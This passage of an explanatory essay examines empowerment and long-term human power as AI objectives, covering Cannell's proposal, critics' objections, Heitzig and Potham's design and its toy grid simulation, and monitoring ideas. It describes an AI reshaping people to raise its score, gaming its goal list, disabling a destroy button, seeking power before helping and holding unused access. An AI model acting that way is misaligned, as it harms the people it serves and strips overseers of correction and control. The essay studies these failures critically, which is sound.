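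His answer works for the lander because landing safely preserves options, but not for people who knowingly give up options for something else, such as the protesters in the commenter's example who volunteer to be tied to a tree. JenniferRM, another participant, raised the most difficult case by asking what the AI would do if she decided to end her life after living fully for centuries. Cannell replied that an AI maximising only her empowerment would not want her to give up. He considered this an advantage because he thinks suffering causes such wishes and nearly everyone would rather have the suffering removed. Someone else answered that several countries permit euthanasia. The dispute is about when to respect a person's decision, and counting their options can't settle it.

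### Raising the score without helping

An AI could also raise its score by changing the person. Steiner argued that if an AI persuaded or altered everyone into wanting power for its own sake, their original goals would no longer matter. Cannell replied that a superhuman AI would gain more by doing the work itself than by brainwashing someone to do it. He added that the AI must preserve a person's identity, because otherwise there is nobody whose empowerment it can measure.

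Steiner replied that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and look for whatever barely satisfies it. If the AI counts anyone who keeps nine tenths of their former habits and attachments as the same person, it can score higher by removing the tenth that most limits that person's power. Cannell concedes that optimising only for empowerment might eventually remove some human values, though not most, and that an AI serving a narrow group of people might try to end reproduction.

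An agent can also score high on empowerment by controlling only what it senses. In a world made of text, a command that repeats whatever the agent types gives it nearly complete control over what it reads next. Cannell therefore prefers to measure influence over the state of the world. A commenter described a worse case, in which the AI forces a person to sit at a box that encrypts whatever they type and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. If they type ten letters and every sequence produces a different universe, they have 47 bits of empowerment, but they can't deliberately choose a universe they would like.

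Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and capacity includes that money as though it were already yours. Elsewhere in the essay, Cannell suggests counting only influence that an agent could realistically work out how to use, which would remove most of the 47 bits. Heitzig and Potham's capability-based measure, individual power, lowers the score further. If each universe is a possible goal and the person can only type at random, their individual power is −47 bits. Both remedies require the AI to judge what people can work out, so the score depends more heavily on the AI's model of their minds.

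A measure based on goals also needs a list of goals, and the AI may be able to influence the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising capability can game the choice of its own goals. They announce a companion manuscript on this failure and a change to the system's architecture meant to fix it. They don't claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself.

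### Softly maximising long-term human power

Heitzig and Potham designed their objective with several of these problems in mind. It starts from individual power, which takes account of goals and human mistakes, and combines it across people in a way that protects those with the least. It then combines the population's power P over time:

T = −log₂ Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP(t)).

The sum is over future steps t, γ discounts later steps, and η sets how strongly the robot avoids periods in which people have little power. Suppose one person will have a total of 4 bits over two steps. With η = 1 and no discounting, the possible divisions score as follows.

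| Power at the first step | Power at the second step | Sum | Heitzig and Potham's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1.00 |
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 4 | 0.68 |
| 0 bits | 4 bits | 4 | −0.09 |

A robot using this score has less reason to make people go without now so that they can have more later, which answers part of Steiner's objection. Using power well still doesn't raise the score. The final score, L, applies the same kind of average to uncertain futures. At the simplest setting, a coin toss between 0 and 4 bits at a single step scores 0.91, while a guaranteed 2 bits scores 2.

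The formula gives a longer course of events a lower score, because every step adds to the sum inside the logarithm. If a person has 2 bits and the interaction ends at once, the score is 2. If it continues for nine more steps with 3 bits at each, the score is −0.46, although the person has become more powerful. A robot that could end the interaction early would therefore have a reason to do so, unless the designer made every course of events equally long. Du and colleagues' bonus had the opposite fault of encouraging the copilot to keep flying.

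"Softly" means that the robot picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power it expects to follow, instead of always taking the action with the highest score. If β is 5, an action worth 1 bit more than another is 32 times as likely, and one worth 0.1 bits more is only 1.4 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that maximised it fully might push those aspects to extremes. The rule protects well against small errors but provides little protection against large ones. With the same β, if a mistake makes a harmful action look 3 bits better than a harmless one, the robot is 32,768 times as likely to take it.

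Heitzig and Potham expect this robot to make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. They also expect it to tend to follow social norms that help people coordinate. They argue that a simple empowerment maximiser would have no reason to do either, because its calculation doesn't include what people believe or expect. They also mention a more modest use of L, as a constraint that prevents a system with some other objective from letting people's long-term power fall below its starting level. In some situations, no available action may satisfy this constraint.

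#### What was simulated

The 2026 paper argues from toy models. The 2025 version by Heitzig and Potham includes a simulation on a small grid with one person and one robot. The person wants to reach a green square behind a locked door, and only the robot can fetch the key and open the door. The robot doesn't know the person's goal and treats every open cell as a possible one.

The robot first learns how a person with each possible goal would behave. It then keeps this model fixed while it learns its own policy, and its choices gradually become less random. In all five training runs, the robot went to the key, picked it up, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way.

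Nobody programmed this sequence, and it includes the final step that many short-sighted assistants miss. But opening the door also increases the number of cells the person can reach, so a robot maximising ordinary empowerment would have had the same reason to do it. The simulation therefore doesn't test what distinguishes the two objectives. It also includes only one person, so it can't test how the robot divides power between people, and the task gave the robot no opportunity to deceive anyone or disable a switch. Heitzig and Potham call for tests in large environments with real people, and for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

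#### The robot marks its own work

The robot calculates human power from its own model of people, so an error in the model can look like an improvement in their lives. In the earlier menu example, a person with a rationality parameter of 3 has 2.40 bits of individual power when choosing from 19 items. A robot that overestimates the parameter as 5 would calculate 3.92 bits for the same person and menu.

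Heitzig and Potham call this danger "wishful thinking". It could enter through the training of the world model, the level of detail, or the choice of goals. If the robot learns its model of people first, as in the simulation, its reward can't distort that model while it learns to act. But this order doesn't correct a model that was wrong from the start, or prevent the robot from acting on people to make the flattering estimate true. In the 2025 version, a person's rationality may depend on the situation, so the robot has an incentive to put people in situations where they think more clearly. The formula would reward giving them a stimulant as much as letting them sleep.

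### The power a helper needs

An AI can do little for people without resources, information and some control over events. Cannell accepts that an AI devoted to human empowerment would therefore begin by seeking power for itself, just as a selfish one would. The two AIs' plans would look much alike at first and diverge only later. He calls this probably bad news, because people couldn't tell the two apart by what they say or do. He suggests inspecting an AI's internal workings and testing it in a sealed simulation that runs long enough for the plans to diverge.

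Such similarity would matter less if people could always stop the system. Cannell thinks an AI's willingness to accept correction is useful only when its objective is wrong, and says that an AI truly seeking your empowerment would also give you power over itself. But people may not know whether the objective is right, and that is when they most need to be able to correct the AI.

Heitzig and Potham find that even their own design limits that power. Their robot usually leaves its pause button working, but under most settings it disables a second button that would destroy it, because the person would then permanently lose its help. In the 2025 version, the robot enables the destroy button only if it estimates that the person is very unlikely to press it, so the button would work mainly when people don't want to use it. The calculation also depends on the robot's estimate of how much help it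 provides, so a robot that overestimates its help is harder to stop.

The robot may also gain power faster than the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham imagine it doing research and sharing all its findings, which gives people more power but gives the robot even more, because only the robot can understand some of them. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if nobody loses power. People would at least depend more on the robot continuing to follow its objective.

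### Monitoring instead of maximising

Many of these failures arise because the system gains from a higher score. People could instead calculate the score separately and use it as a warning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that seems to call for such a warning. As AI systems take over more of institutions' work, people may lose control through many small transfers, none of which looks alarming by itself.

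Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that their floor on goal revelation, calculated from people's success rate and the rate expected by chance, could be used to track such losses. If people would reach one goal in four by chance and their success rate falls from 80% to 60%, the floor falls from 0.96 bits to 0.40. When a goal is a recognisable pattern of events, a program can check the logs to see whether people reached it. No one has yet tested the proposal on a deployed system.

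The monitor's formula also assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over the list, which can hide gradual disempowerment. Suppose an assistant has persuaded everyone to want the same one of four rooms and then takes them there. They succeed every time, so the formula gives a full 2 bits, but the true goal revelation is zero because an observer already knew what they wanted. Anyone using the floor would therefore have to track the variety of people's goals as well as their success.

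Some studies of deployed assistants use "empowerment" in a different sense. *Who's in Charge?*, the large study of real-world conversations, looks for signs that an assistant may distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, rather than calculating a channel capacity. This can detect a persuasive falsehood that leaves every physical option open, but the results can't be compared with the empowerment measured in bits in the assistance experiments.

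Evaluators can also use empowerment to monitor the AI itself. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner estimate agents' effective empowerment from records of their actions and what followed. Agents with higher estimates tended to perform better in language games and web-browsing tasks. The method could therefore help evaluators compare agents without writing a separate scoring rule for every task.

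Effective empowerment is less suited to detecting an agent that holds power in reserve. An agent that obtains an administrator's password but never uses it gains no effective empowerment from it, like the person who never touches the light switch. Capacity would count the password, but it would also count every password the agent could type by luck. To distinguish passwords the agent knows from those it could only guess, an evaluator has to know what the agent can work out, and that changes as the agent becomes more capable, even if its access stays the same.
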